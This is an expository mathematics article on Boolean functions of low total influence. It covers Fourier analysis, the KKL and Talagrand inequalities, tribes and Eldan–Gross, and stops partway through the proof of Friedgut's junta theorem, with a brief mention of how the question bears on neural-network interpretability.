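# Junta theorems: when a Boolean function of low total influence depends on few variables

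## What are influence, total influence and a junta?

A Boolean function takes a list of two-valued inputs and returns a two-valued output. A voting rule for two candidates is a Boolean function of the ballots, and a circuit with one output wire computes a Boolean function of the signals on its input wires. Mathematicians and computer scientists study how the output of such a function behaves on average when the inputs are drawn at random. Junta theorems in this field address whether a function really depends on only a few of its inputs if its output seldom changes when a single input flips. This line of work goes back to a 1988 paper by Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial. Ehud Friedgut proved its central theorem ten years later.

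Whether a function depends on few variables matters in practice to researchers who try to explain neural networks. They break a network's internal activity into features, which Thompson, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) describe as interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses dictionaries of 32,000 to a million features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model with dozens of layers. Most features are inactive on any given input, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) puts the number that need checking in the hundreds, out of 10,000 to 100,000. But different inputs activate different features, so the list for one input doesn't cover a behaviour across all inputs. If a yes/no behaviour such as refusing a request depended on only twenty features across all inputs, a person could check every one.

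### The definitions

Here, a Boolean function of n variables is a map f from {−1,1}ⁿ to {−1,1}. The **influence** of variable i, written Inf_i, is the probability that flipping xᵢ alone changes f(x), when the input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is chosen uniformly at random. The **total influence** I is the sum Inf_1 + … + Inf_n.

The total influence I is also the average, over random inputs, of the number of variables whose flip would change the output. This follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. O'Donnell (2014) therefore also calls it "average sensitivity" in the standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. If the 2ⁿ inputs are seen as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two corners that differ in one coordinate, then I/n is the fraction of edges whose two ends have different outputs.

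A **k-junta** is a Boolean function that depends on at most k of its variables. The name comes from viewing the function as a voting rule. Minzer (2021), in *Topics in Combinatorics*, describes a junta as a rule under which only the votes of a small set of participants count. The 1-juntas are the two constants, the single variables and their negations.

Two functions are **ε-close** if they disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The theorems must allow this error because changing a constant function's output on just one of the 2ⁿ inputs makes it depend on all n variables. The new function is not a k-junta for any k below n, even though it differs from a constant on only a 2⁻ⁿ fraction of inputs.

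Influence began as a measure of voting power. According to O'Donnell's historical notes, the geneticist Penrose introduced it in 1946, and the lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and sued the Nassau County Board in New York over its voting system. The board's six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, with 58 needed to win. Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes, while a member with 31 votes and all three smaller members together had only 56. The majority of the three largest members therefore decided every vote, so the rule was a 3-junta and the other members, including the one with 21 votes, had zero influence.

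Even if each variable seldom changes the result, a few variables may not be enough to determine it. In a majority vote among 101 people, one voter changes the result only when the other hundred split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. Each voter's influence is therefore small, but no short list of voters settles the outcome. The total influence is about 8, and it grows with the number of voters, which is why Friedgut's theorem puts its condition on the total.

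### Three-bit majority, worked out

The main tool for studying total influence is the **Fourier expansion**, which writes f as a sum of products of the input variables, each with a real coefficient. For a set S of variables, let x_S be the product of the xᵢ with i in S, and let x_∅ = 1 for the empty set. Then

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) x_S, summed over all sets S, where f̂(S) = E[f(x) x_S].

Here E means the average over random inputs. The number f̂(S) is the fraction of inputs where f and the product x_S are equal, minus the fraction where they differ.

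Let f be the majority of three bits.

- The empty set: f is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, so f̂(∅) = 0.
- A single variable: f differs from x₁ only when x₂ and x₃ both oppose x₁, which has probability 1/4. So f̂({1}) = 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and by symmetry the other two variables have the same coefficient.
- A pair: flipping all three bits reverses f but leaves x₁x₂ alone, so the inputs cancel two by two and the coefficient is 0.
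- All three: on the two unanimous inputs f equals x₁x₂x₃, and on the six split inputs it has the opposite sign. So f̂({1,2,3}) = (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2.

The expansion is therefore

Maj₃(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

At (1, 1, −1), for example, it gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should.

The influences need no Fourier analysis. The first bit matters exactly when the other two disagree, so Inf_1 = 1/2, and likewise for the others. The total influence is 3/2. The squared coefficients, which go by the name of **Fourier weights**, contain the same information:

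| Set S | Coefficient | Weight | Size of S × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| each single variable (three sets) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| each pair (three sets) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all three variables | −1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Over all eight sets, the weights add up to 1 and the last column adds up to the total influence, which is 3/2 here. Both facts hold in general.

### Reading influence off the coefficients

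Everything rests on one observation. If S and T are different sets, then E[x_S x_T] = 0. Any variable in both sets contributes xᵢ² = 1 and drops out, and what remains is a product of at least one independent fair ±1 bit, whose average is zero. If S = T the average is 1. The 2ⁿ products are thus perpendicular unit vectors in a space of dimension 2ⁿ, so every function has exactly one expansion. Squaring the expansion and averaging kills all the cross terms and leaves **Parseval's identity**:

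E[f(x)²] = Σ f̂(S)².

For a ±1-valued function the left side is 1, so the weights add up to 1 and form a probability distribution over sets of variables.

To get at influence, define the derivative of f in direction i as

D_i f(x) = [f(x with xᵢ = 1) − f(x with xᵢ = −1)] / 2.

This is ±1 when flipping xᵢ changes the output and 0 when it does not, so the average of its square is Inf_i. Now take the derivative of the expansion term by term. A product without xᵢ has the same value in both places and cancels. A product with xᵢ loses that factor and keeps its coefficient. Parseval's identity, applied to what is left, gives

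Inf_i = Σ f̂(S)², summed over the sets S that contain i.

Summing over all i counts the weight on each set S once for every element of S. Hence

I = Σ |S| f̂(S)².

Total influence is the average size of a set picked with probability equal to its weight. For three-bit majority, the set has size 1 with probability 3/4 and size 3 with probability 1/4, so the total influence is 3/2.

Two inequalities follow almost at once. The variance of f is E[f²] − E[f]², and since E[f] = f̂(∅), it equals the weight on all the nonempty sets. Each nonempty set has size at least 1, so

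I ≥ Var(f).

This is the **Poincaré inequality**. Equality requires all the weight to lie on the empty set and the single variables, and O'Donnell points out that among Boolean functions only the 1-juntas satisfy this condition. A balanced function, which has equally many +1 and −1 outputs, has variance 1, so its total influence is at least 1 and some variable has influence at least 1/n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial raised the 1/n bound to a constant times (log n)/n.

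The Poincaré inequality already settles the opening question when the total influence is very small. If the rarer output has probability α, the variance is 4α(1 − α). A function with I = 0.1 must therefore have α below 2.6%, so it is 0.026-close to a constant. Harper proved a sharper inequality in 1964, which O'Donnell gives in the simplified form I ≥ 2α log₂(1/α). It lowers the bound on α to about 0.7%. Functions with total influence far below 1 are therefore nearly constant. The interesting range starts around 1 and includes values like 3 or 10 that stay fixed as n grows.

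The second inequality concerns the **Fourier tail** beyond k, the total weight on products of more than k variables. Every set in the tail has size above k, so k times the tail is at most Σ |S| f̂(S)², and

Fourier tail beyond k ≤ I/k.

This is Markov's inequality applied to the size of the random set. For example, for any n, a function with total influence 3 has at least 90% of its weight on products of at most 30 variables.

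This bound does not yet produce a junta, because it limits how many variables each product contains but not how many different variables appear across all the products. A billion variables, for example, can form a billion products of one variable each. Majority is a function with this problem. O'Donnell derives that for small ε and large n, all but ε of its weight lies on products of at most 9/ε² variables, a number that does not depend on n, yet majority is far from a junta.

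### Five standard functions

| Function of n bits | Total influence | Value at n = 101 | Close to a junta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0 | it is a 0-junta |
| single variable | 1 | 1 | it is a 1-junta |
| AND | n·2^(1−n) | about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | yes, to a constant |
| parity | n | 101 | no |
| majority (n odd) | about 0.80√n | 8.04 | no |

AND is on only when all its inputs are on. Flipping variable i changes the output only if the other n − 1 bits are all on, so each variable has influence 2^(1−n). In *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, Bun (2022) uses AND to warn against judging a function's simplicity by its degree, the size of the largest product in its expansion. AND has a nonzero coefficient on the product of all n variables, so its degree is n, the maximum, yet it differs from a constant function on only one input.

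Parity is the product x₁x₂⋯xₙ, so flipping any one variable changes its value. It is also as far from a junta as a function can get. If a junta ignores at least one variable, we can pair up the inputs that differ only in that variable. The junta gives both inputs in a pair the same output, while parity gives them opposite outputs. The two functions therefore disagree on exactly half of all inputs, even if the junta depends on 100 of 101 variables.

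For the majority function, knowing some of the variables helps, but the error falls slowly as more become known. Suppose someone sees a fraction α of the ballots in a large election. Their best guess is the majority of those ballots, and by the usual Gaussian approximation for sums of coin tosses, this guess is wrong with probability about arccos(√α)/π. The error is 25% after seeing half the ballots, and reducing it to 10% requires seeing about 90% of them, so the number of variables needed grows in proportion to n.

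No row whose total influence stays bounded as n grows has a "no" in the last column. Five examples don't prove that this holds for every Boolean function, but Friedgut's theorem does.

### Factors of four, and other conventions

The constants in formulas for influence depend on how a paper encodes the output. Many papers use 0 and 1, which amounts to replacing f by g = (1 − f)/2. Flipping an input bit changes g exactly when it changes f, so influence as a probability stays the same. But every Fourier coefficient except the one on the empty set halves in size, so its square shrinks by a factor of 4. Kelman, Khot and colleagues therefore write I = 4 Σ |S| f̂(S)² in *Theorems of KKL, Friedgut, and Talagrand via Random Restrictions and Log-Sobolev Inequality*. Other authors define influence through the squared derivative and leave out the 4. Minzer gives both definitions and remarks that for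 0/1 outputs they agree only up to that factor.

The variance shrinks as well, from 1 for a balanced function with ±1 outputs to 1/4 with 0/1 outputs. Kelman and colleagues state the Poincaré inequality for 0/1 functions as I ≥ Var(f), but the stronger inequality I ≥ 4Var(f) also holds. The factor of 4 doesn't matter in a theorem with an unspecified constant, but when I appears in an exponent, as it does in Friedgut's theorem, losing that factor turns a bound of 2¹⁰ variables into one of 2⁴⁰.

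Some texts use other scales. *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026) counts the cube's boundary edges without dividing, so parity has total influence n·2^(n−1) instead of the n in the table above. Some authors define influence by redrawing a variable at random instead of flipping it, which halves the value because a redrawn bit keeps its old value half the time. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) reports that an earlier definition of the influence of a set of variables gives half the value that its own definition does.

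Relabelling the inputs from ±1 to 0/1 leaves influences unchanged, because flipping an input means the same thing under either labelling, but it does change the polynomial. Rothvoss (2025) shows in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, lecture notes with the same title as O'Donnell's book, that the degree stays the same while the coefficients come from a different formula. With 0/1 inputs and outputs, AND is the single product y₁y₂⋯yₙ, whereas with ±1 inputs its expansion has a nonzero coefficient on every set of variables when n is at least 2.

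## Can every variable have very little influence?

For a balanced function, the Poincaré inequality guarantees only that some variable has influence at least 1/n. In *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988), Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that, for large n, no balanced function can have total influence near 1 spread evenly, with every variable's influence around 1/n.

By the KKL theorem, there is a constant c > 0 such that every Boolean function f of n variables has a variable with influence at least c·Var(f)·(log n)/n.

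Averaging alone shows that some variable has influence at least Var(f)/n. The extra factor grows slowly, and with the constant derived below it is about 5 for a million variables. But the proof also gives a bound that doesn't depend on n. For example, if a balanced function has total influence at most 3, some variable has influence at least 1/729. Extending that argument gives Friedgut's theorem.

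### Bribing one voter

The question came from the design of voting rules. Suppose several people who don't trust each other want to toss a coin together. Each contributes a random bit, and a rule f turns the bits into a result. In *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, Ben-Or and Linial (1985) looked for rules under which a few cheaters can bias the result only slightly.

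Bun (2022), in *Lecture Notes 7*, computes what a candidate gains by bribing voter i while everyone else votes at random. The voting rule f is balanced, and changing a vote to +1 never changes the result to −1. The bribe moves the average of f from 0 to Inf_i in the candidate's favour, so the chance of winning rises from 1/2 to (1 + Inf_i)/2. In a majority vote of 101 people, where each influence is about 8%, one bribe raises the chance to 54%. If a single voter decides the result, bribing that voter raises it to 100%. The safest rule against one bribe is therefore the one whose largest influence is smallest.

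Ben-Or and Linial found a nearly balanced rule, now known as tribes, in which every influence is about (log n)/n. They conjectured that no balanced rule can make the largest influence smaller by more than a constant factor. According to Kahn and colleagues, Noga Alon had raised the lower bound on the largest influence from the trivial 1/n to about 2/n, and Chor and Geréb-Graus had raised it to about 3/n. Kahn and colleagues proved the conjecture in a stronger form. If f has its rarer output with probability p, the sum of the squared influences is at least a constant times p²(log n)²/n. The largest of n squares is at least their average, so some influence is at least a constant times p(log n)/n.

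### The hypercontractive inequality

The proof measures what random noise does to a function. Let x be a random input and let y be a copy of x in which each bit flips independently with probability 1/3. The product xᵢyᵢ is then +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3, so its average is 1/3. The bits are independent, so the average of x_S y_S is 3^(−|S|), and for any real-valued function g on the cube

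E[g(x)g(y)] = Σ 3^(−|S|) ĝ(S)².

The right side is the Fourier weight of g after damping, which multiplies the weight on single variables by 1/3, the weight on pairs by 1/9, and so on.

The **hypercontractive inequality** implies that if g takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, and is nonzero on a fraction t of inputs, then Σ 3^(−|S|) ĝ(S)² ≤ t^(3/2).

The weight of g before damping is t, by Parseval's identity, so damping leaves at most a fraction √t of it. If g equals 1 on a set A and 0 elsewhere, this means that if we pick a random point of A and flip each bit with probability 1/3, the chance that the resulting point is still in A is at most √t. For a set that covers one input in 10,000, the chance is at most 1%.

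When t is small, the inequality implies that most of g's weight is on large sets. Damping multiplies the weight on each set of at most k variables by at least 3^(−k), so by the inequality these sets carry at most a fraction 3^k·√t of the total weight. For example, if g is nonzero on one input in a million, at most 81/1000 of its weight is on sets of four or fewer variables.

O'Donnell gives a short proof. Let T be the operation that multiplies the coefficient on each set S by 3^(−|S|/2), so that E[(Tg)²] is the damped weight. The main step is to show that every real-valued g satisfies

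E[(Tg)⁴] ≤ (E[g²])².

This is an induction on n. With no variables g is constant and the two sides are equal. Otherwise write g = xₙd + e, where d and e do not involve xₙ. Then Tg = xₙ·Td/√3 + Te. In the fourth power, the terms with an odd power of xₙ average to zero, which leaves

E[(Tg)⁴] = (1/9)·E[(Td)⁴] + 2·E[(Td)²(Te)²] + E[(Te)⁴].

The coefficient 2 is the product of 6, from the binomial expansion, and 1/3, from the damping. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the middle term by 2·√(E[(Td)⁴]·E[(Te)⁴]). The induction hypothesis, applied to d and e, then bounds the whole expression by (E[d²] + E[e²])², which equals (E[g²])².

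It remains to turn this into a bound on the damped weight, which we can call A. Since T only multiplies coefficients, A = E[(Tg)·(Tg)] = E[g·T(Tg)]. Hölder's inequality and the fourth-power bound, applied to the function Tg, give

A ≤ (E|g|^(4/3))^(3/4) · (E[(T(Tg))⁴])^(1/4) ≤ (E|g|^(4/3))^(3/4) · √A.

Dividing by √A and squaring gives A ≤ (E|g|^(4/3))^(3/2). If g takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, the average of |g|^(4/3) is t, so A ≤ t^(3/2), which completes the proof.

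For the KKL theorem, the function to put in is the derivative D_i f, which is nonzero on exactly a fraction Inf_i of inputs and has the coefficients of f on the sets containing i, with i removed from each set. Therefore

Σ 3^(−(|S|−1)) f̂(S)², summed over the sets S that contain i, is at most Inf_i^(3/2).

Without the damping, the sum would equal Inf_i. A variable with small influence thus has nearly all of that influence on products of many variables. If this holds for every variable, f has most of its weight on large sets, and the total influence, which is the average size of those sets, must be large. The two-valued output is essential because the derivative of a real-valued function could be small everywhere instead of zero almost everywhere.

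Aline Bonami proved the general inequality in a 1970 thesis. According to O'Donnell's notes, the thesis was in French, and most English-speaking mathematicians didn't know of it for about a decade. Kahn, Kalai and Linial credited the inequality to William Beckner. Friedgut (2022) says in *KKL's influence on me* that their paper was so influential because it brought this tool into a combinatorial problem.

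### The proof for balanced functions

Let f be balanced, and let M be its largest influence. The argument, which both O'Donnell and Bun present, bounds the damped weight Σ 3^(−|S|) f̂(S)² from above and below.

**From below.** The weights f̂(S)² form a probability distribution over sets, and the average size of a set is I. The function 3^(−s) is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average:

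Σ 3^(−|S|) f̂(S)² ≥ 3^(−I).

**From above.** Since f is balanced, the empty set has no weight, and every other set has size at least 1. Multiplying each term by |S| can therefore only increase the sum. Counting a set |S| times is the same as counting it once for each variable it contains, so

Σ 3^(−|S|) f̂(S)² ≤ Σ |S| 3^(−|S|) f̂(S)² ≤ (1/3)·Σᵢ Inf_i^(3/2),

where the last step uses the bound on derivatives. The factor 1/3 appears because each derivative has one variable fewer in its products. Finally Inf_i^(3/2) ≤ √M·Inf_i, and the influences add up to I, so the damped weight is at most (1/3)·√M·I.

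**Together.** From 3^(−I) ≤ (1/3)·√M·I it follows that

M ≥ 9·9^(−I)/I².

This is the **dimension-free form** of the KKL theorem. At I = 1 it gives M ≥ 1, which is exact because a balanced function with total influence 1 is a single variable or its negation. The bound falls to 1/36 at I = 2, 1/729 at I = 3, and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at I = 10. If f is neither balanced nor constant, the same proof works with I/Var(f) in place of I.

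We can prove the version with log n just by considering two cases. Let f be balanced, and let L = log₂ n.

- If I ≥ L/4, the average influence is already at least L/(4n), and so is the largest.
- If I < L/4, the dimension-free form gives M > 144·n^(−0.793)/L². This is at least L/(4n) provided that 576·n^(0.207) ≥ L³. That holds for every n ≥ 2. The margin is narrowest near n = 2 million, where the left side is about 11,600 and the right side about 9,100.

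Every balanced function therefore has a variable with influence at least (log₂ n)/(4n). The same calculation gives a lower bound of Var(f) · (log₂ n)/(4n) for unbalanced functions, so the KKL theorem holds with c = 1/4 and base-2 logarithms.

A different amount of noise gives a better constant for large n. O'Donnell obtains a bound close to ½·Var(f)·(ln n)/n, which was the best known when his book appeared in 2014. The bound first appeared in Falik and Samorodnitsky's *Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences*, where they describe their proof as combinatorial. O'Donnell disagrees because he reserves that word for proofs that don't use real-valued functions at all, and he knows of no such proof of KKL.

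If every variable of a balanced f can be carried to every other by some symmetry of f, then all the influences are equal and, by the theorem, the total influence is at least (log₂ n)/4. Graph properties are the standard example. The variables are the possible edges, and renaming the vertices can carry any edge to any other. Friedgut and Kalai used this in 1996 to show that, as the edge probability increases, a monotone property of random graphs on n vertices goes from rare to nearly certain within an interval of length O(1/log n).

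### Tribes: a rule that meets the bound

The tribes function takes n variables, divided into s groups ("tribes") of w variables each, and is on if every variable in at least one group is on. It is therefore an OR of s ANDs. If the variables are votes on a proposal, the proposal passes when at least one tribe supports it unanimously.

A given group is entirely on with probability 2^(−w), so the output is off with probability (1 − 2^(−w))^s. Taking s ≈ 2^w·ln 2 makes this probability about 1/2, so n is about w·2^w·ln 2.

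One variable decides the output when two things happen. The other w − 1 members of its group are all on, which has probability 2^(−(w−1)), and no other group is entirely on, which has probability about 1/2. Hence

Inf_i ≈ 2^(−(w−1)) · ½ = 2^(−w), and I ≈ n·2^(−w) ≈ w·ln 2.

O'Donnell solves for w and shows that each influence is about (ln n)/n. No balanced function can therefore improve on tribes by more than a constant factor, and the log n in the KKL theorem cannot be replaced by a faster-growing function.

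For w = 20 there are 726,817 groups and about 14.5 million variables. Each variable has influence 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the total influence is about 13.9. The table compares these influences with the lower bounds and with the influences for majority on the same number of variables.

| Group width w | Variables n | Averaging bound, 1/n | KKL bound, (log₂ n)/(4n) | Influence in tribes | Influence in majority |
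|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 0.0095 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 7,090 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | about 9.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 14,536,340 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

At w = 20, a single voter has about 1/220 as much influence under tribes as under majority, but bribing the 20 voters in any one group is enough to pass the proposal.

Tribes also limits how far the dimension-free bound can be improved. Since I ≈ w·ln 2, its largest influence, 2^(−w), is about e^(−I). Any lower bound on M in terms of I alone must therefore fall exponentially, and only the base can be improved. The proof above gives a base of 9, and O'Donnell's more careful choice of noise gives any constant above e² ≈ 7.4. Because of tribes, the base can't go below e ≈ 2.7. This exponential leads to the exponentially large juntas in Friedgut's theorem. Juntas that large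 are sometimes needed, because no function of three quarters of the variables of tribes approximates it to within a certain fixed error.

### Talagrand's inequality

The KKL theorem concerns only the largest influence. In 1994 Michel Talagrand proved an inequality that involves all of them. Chen, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities via Curvature*, state it as

Σᵢ Inf_i / (1 + log(1/Inf_i)) ≥ c·Var(f),

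with c a positive constant and variables of zero influence contributing nothing. This strengthens the Poincaré inequality, up to the constant, by giving small influences less credit. With natural logarithms, a variable of influence 1 adds 1 to the sum. A million variables of influence one in a million have the same total influence, but together they add only 1/14.8, or about 0.07.

The KKL theorem follows in a few lines. Every denominator is at least 1 + log(1/M), so the sum is at most I/(1 + log(1/M)), and therefore

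I ≥ c·Var(f)·(1 + log(1/M)).

If M is at least 1/√n, it is far above (log n)/n, so the bound already holds. Otherwise log(1/M) is more than half of log n, so I is at least (c/2)·Var(f)·log n, and the average influence is at least (c/2)·Var(f)·(log n)/n. Solving the displayed inequality for M gives the dimension-free form, with an unspecified constant in the exponent.

Talagrand's inequality leaves little room for improvement. In *On the Converse of Talagrand's Influence Inequality*, Klein, Levi and colleagues (2015) proved that, for any numbers a₁, …, aₙ between 0 and 1, there is a roughly balanced function with each Inf_i below aᵢ whenever the sum of aᵢ/(1 − log aᵢ) exceeds a certain constant. So Talagrand's sum determines whether there is a voting rule with given limits on each voter's power, except when the sum falls between two constants.

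### A proof by random restriction

Kelman and colleagues gave a different proof in 2020, based on fixing most of the variables at random. They first explain it in an idealised case.

Suppose f is balanced, its influences are all at most 1/√n, and all its weight lies on sets of about d variables. If we leave each variable free with probability 1/d and fix the others to random values, a set of about d variables contains exactly one free variable with at least a constant probability. A good share of the restricted function's weight therefore falls on single variables. In the ideal case, the restricted function always equals one free variable, and the fixed bits determine which one.

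The settings of the fixed bits now form a smaller cube, divided into regions. Region A_j contains the settings under which x_j determines the output. Flipping x_j then always changes the output, so A_j takes up at most a fraction Inf_j of the smaller cube, and hence at most 1/√n. By Harper's inequality, a random point in a region of fraction μ has on average at least log₂(1/μ) neighbours outside it, which here is at least (log₂ n)/2. Moving to a neighbour in another region A_k makes x_k the output instead of x_j, and these two bits differ half the time. The total influence is therefore at least (log₂ n)/4, and some variable has influence at least (log₂ n)/(4n).

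For a general f, the restricted function need not be a single variable. Kelman and colleagues therefore follow its coefficient on each free x_j, which is a real-valued function of the fixed bits. They replace Harper's inequality with the **log-Sobolev inequality**, which Leonard Gross proved in 1975. It guarantees that the total influence of a real-valued function g is at least half the entropy of g², where the entropy of a nonnegative function h is E[h log h] − E[h]·log E[h]. Entropy is large relative to the average of h when h is concentrated on few inputs. So, like Harper's inequality, the log-Sobolev inequality implies that if g² is concentrated on few inputs, the total influence of g is large relative to the average of g².

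The weight of f may also be spread over sets of very different sizes, so Kelman and colleagues group the sizes into ranges from d to 2d. Using only the heaviest range loses a factor of log log n, which they recover by summing the contributions of many ranges. They acknowledge that the log-Sobolev and hypercontractive inequalities are equivalent, so the proof does not rest on a weaker tool. Its advantage is that it shows that the logarithm comes from the boundaries of small regions, and the same outline proves Friedgut's and Talagrand's theorems.

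### The Eldan–Gross inequality

The KKL theorem's lower bound is accurate for tribes but far too low for majority, whose influences are of order 1/√n and exceed the guaranteed (log n)/n by a factor of order √n/log n. In *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019), Ronen Eldan and Renan Gross take this gap as a sign that total influence may be the wrong measure of boundary for some functions. The paper also proves the inequality now named after them.

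Let s(x) be the number of variables whose flip would change f at the input x. The average of s is the total influence. In a majority vote of 101 people, s(x) is 51 when the margin is a single vote, because any of the 51 winners could reverse the result, and 0 otherwise. A one-vote margin has probability about 0.158, so the total influence is about 8.04. The average of √s is only about 1.13, and it stays near that value as the number of voters grows.

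Talagrand had proved in 1993 that E[√s] is at least a constant times Var(f)·√log(e/Var(f)). For balanced functions this is just a positive constant. *High-Order Talagrand and Eldan–Gross Inequalities via Besov-Type Variance Functionals* (2026) notes that the bound is tight for majority but not for tribes, the reverse of the situation with KKL. Talagrand asked in 1997 for a single inequality that covers both, and Eldan and Gross found it. With W for the sum of the squared influences,

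E[√s] ≥ C·Var(f)·√log(1 + e/W).

For a majority vote with many voters, W is about 0.64, the square root on the right is about 1.3, and the average of √s is 1.13. For tribes with w = 20, W is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, the square root is about 3.5, and the average of √s is at most √I, or 3.7. In both cases the two sides are of the same order.

Eldan, Kindler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* that the inequality implies KKL. For a balanced f, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[√s] ≤ √I, so I is at least C²·log(1 + e/W). If W is below 1/√n, the total influence is at least a constant times log n. If W is larger, some squared influence is at least n^(−3/2), and that variable has influence at least n^(−3/4), well above (log n)/n for large n.

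Eldan and Gross used stochastic analysis, following a random path through the cube. Eldan and colleagues replaced this with an elementary argument, and Ivanisvili and Zhang (2024), in *On the Eldan-Gross inequality*, gave a proof of a few pages that also covers biased inputs. It compares two estimates of how much variance noise removes. Let f_t be f with the coefficient on each set S multiplied by e^(−t|S|), and let ε = 1 − e^(−2t). For fair bits the estimates are

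Var(f) − Var(f_t) ≤ √(πε)·E[√s]

and

Var(f_t) ≤ W^θ·Var(f)^(1−θ), with θ = ε/(2 − ε).

By an isoperimetric inequality of Bobkov and Götze, a little noise cannot remove much of the variance of a function with a small boundary. Hypercontractivity, applied to one variable at a time, gives an upper bound on the variance that remains, which implies that the noise removes a lot of variance when the influences are small.

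For a balanced f with W below 1/e, choose the noise so that ε = 1/ln(1/W). Then θ is at least ε/2, and W^θ is at most e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. The noise has removed at least 0.39 of the variance, so

E[√s] ≥ 0.39/√(πε) ≈ 0.22·√ln(1/W).

If W ≥ 1/e, letting t tend to infinity removes all the variance and gives E[√s] ≥ 1/√π ≈ 0.56. This bound is enough because the logarithm in the Eldan–Gross inequality is bounded when W ≥ 1/e.

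## Why does small total influence make a function close to a junta?

The KKL theorem guarantees a single influential variable, but replacing a function by a junta requires a list J of variables to keep and a bound on the error from ignoring all the others. For some functions, a few lines of algebra give that bound. Friedgut's theorem also covers the hard case, where a function has a great many variables of tiny influence.

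### When the ignored influences add up to little

If we see only the variables in J, the best guess for f(x) is the more common output among the inputs that agree with x on J. If m(x) is the average of f over those inputs, the rarer output has probability (1 − |m(x)|)/2 among them. The best function of the variables in J therefore differs from f on a fraction E[(1 − |m|)/2] of all inputs.

The Fourier expansion of m is easy to find. Averaging over the variables outside J turns every product that contains one of them into zero and leaves the other products alone, so m consists of the terms f̂(S) x_S with S inside J. Let W be the weight of f on all the remaining sets, which contain at least one variable outside J. By Parseval's identity, E[m²] = 1 − W. Since |m| is at most 1, it is at least m², and therefore

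error ≤ (1 − E[m²])/2 = W/2.

Because 1 − m² = (1 − |m|)(1 + |m|) ≤ 2(1 − |m|), the error is also at least W/4, so the upper bound of W/2 is at most twice the true error.

Each set that counts towards W contains some variable i outside J, so its weight is part of Inf_i. Hence

error ≤ W/2 ≤ ½·Σ Inf_i, summed over the variables i outside J.

For example, let J contain the first two bits of three-bit majority. The third bit matters only when these two disagree, which happens half the time, so the best guess from J is wrong a quarter of the time. The sets that contain the third variable have total weight 1/2, and the third variable has influence 1/2, so both bounds give exactly 1/4.

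We can also bound W by the sum of influences without Fourier analysis. Redrawing a single variable xᵢ at random changes the output with probability Inf_i/2. If we redraw all the variables outside J one after another, the final output differs from the original with probability at most half the sum of their influences. This probability is exactly W/2, so a resampling test can estimate W even when we have no explicit formula for the function.

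This is enough for some functions with many variables. Let the inputs be the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and let f be +1 if the number exceeds a fixed threshold. *Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]ⁿ via the Junta Theorem* (2026) uses functions of this kind to break continuous inputs into fair bits. The j-th digit can affect the comparison only if the j − 1 digits before it all match the threshold, so its influence is at most 2^(−(j−1)). The total influence is therefore below 2, however many digits there are. The influences of the digits after the tenth add up to less than 1/512, so ignoring those digits causes an error below 1/1024.

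We can sort the variables by influence and keep the most influential ones until the influences of the rest add up to at most 2ε. The variables we kept then determine f up to an error of ε.

### When many tiny influences add up to a lot

This method fails once the ignored influences add up to 1, because the bound on the error is then 1/2, and one of the two constant functions always has error at most 1/2.

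The sum of the influences of the variables we ignore can greatly overestimate the error. Let f be a tribes function with 26,214 groups of 20 variables, which is too few groups for it to be balanced. Each of its 524,280 variables has influence about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of about 0.98. If we ignore all of them, the sum of influences bounds the error by 49%, and keeping even ten thousand of them would hardly change this bound. But f is on for only 2.5% of inputs, so the error of the constant "off" is also 2.5%.

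Friedgut describes the main difficulty as the possibility that a collection of variables has a large joint effect even though each one has a small effect by itself. A question in geometry led to the theorem. Among sets that contain half the corners of the cube, those that a single variable decides have the fewest boundary edges, 2^(n−1). A set with c times as many boundary edges has total influence c. The question was whether such a set must be close to one that a few variables decide, where "few" depends only on c and the accuracy.

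Friedgut (1998) proved in *Boolean Functions With Low Average Sensitivity Depend On Few Coordinates* that for every Boolean function f with total influence I, and every ε between 0 and 1, there is a Boolean function g that depends on at most 2^(O(I/ε)) variables and disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This result is called **Friedgut's junta theorem**. Here O(I/ε) means a constant times I/ε, where the constant is the same for all functions. The bound does not depend on n, the number of variables of f.

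Every k-junta has total influence at most k, since the variables it ignores have influence zero (Hamed Hatami's lecture notes, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*). Friedgut's theorem is therefore a partial converse, with an exponential loss in the number of variables.

By hypercontractivity, the weight that involves variables of tiny influence lies almost entirely on products of many variables. A function with small total influence has little weight on such products, so its variables of tiny influence carry little weight in total. Kelman and colleagues say informally that all the variables of low influence combined barely affect the output.

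### The proof, with explicit constants

Let k = I/ε, and let J be the set of variables with influence at least τ, a threshold that we choose at the end. The influences add up to I, so J has at most I/τ members. The error is at most W/2, where W is the weight on sets with at least one variable outside J, so we can bound the error by ε by showing that W is at most 2ε.

Start with the sets of more than k variables. By the tail bound, their total weight is at most I/k, which is ε.

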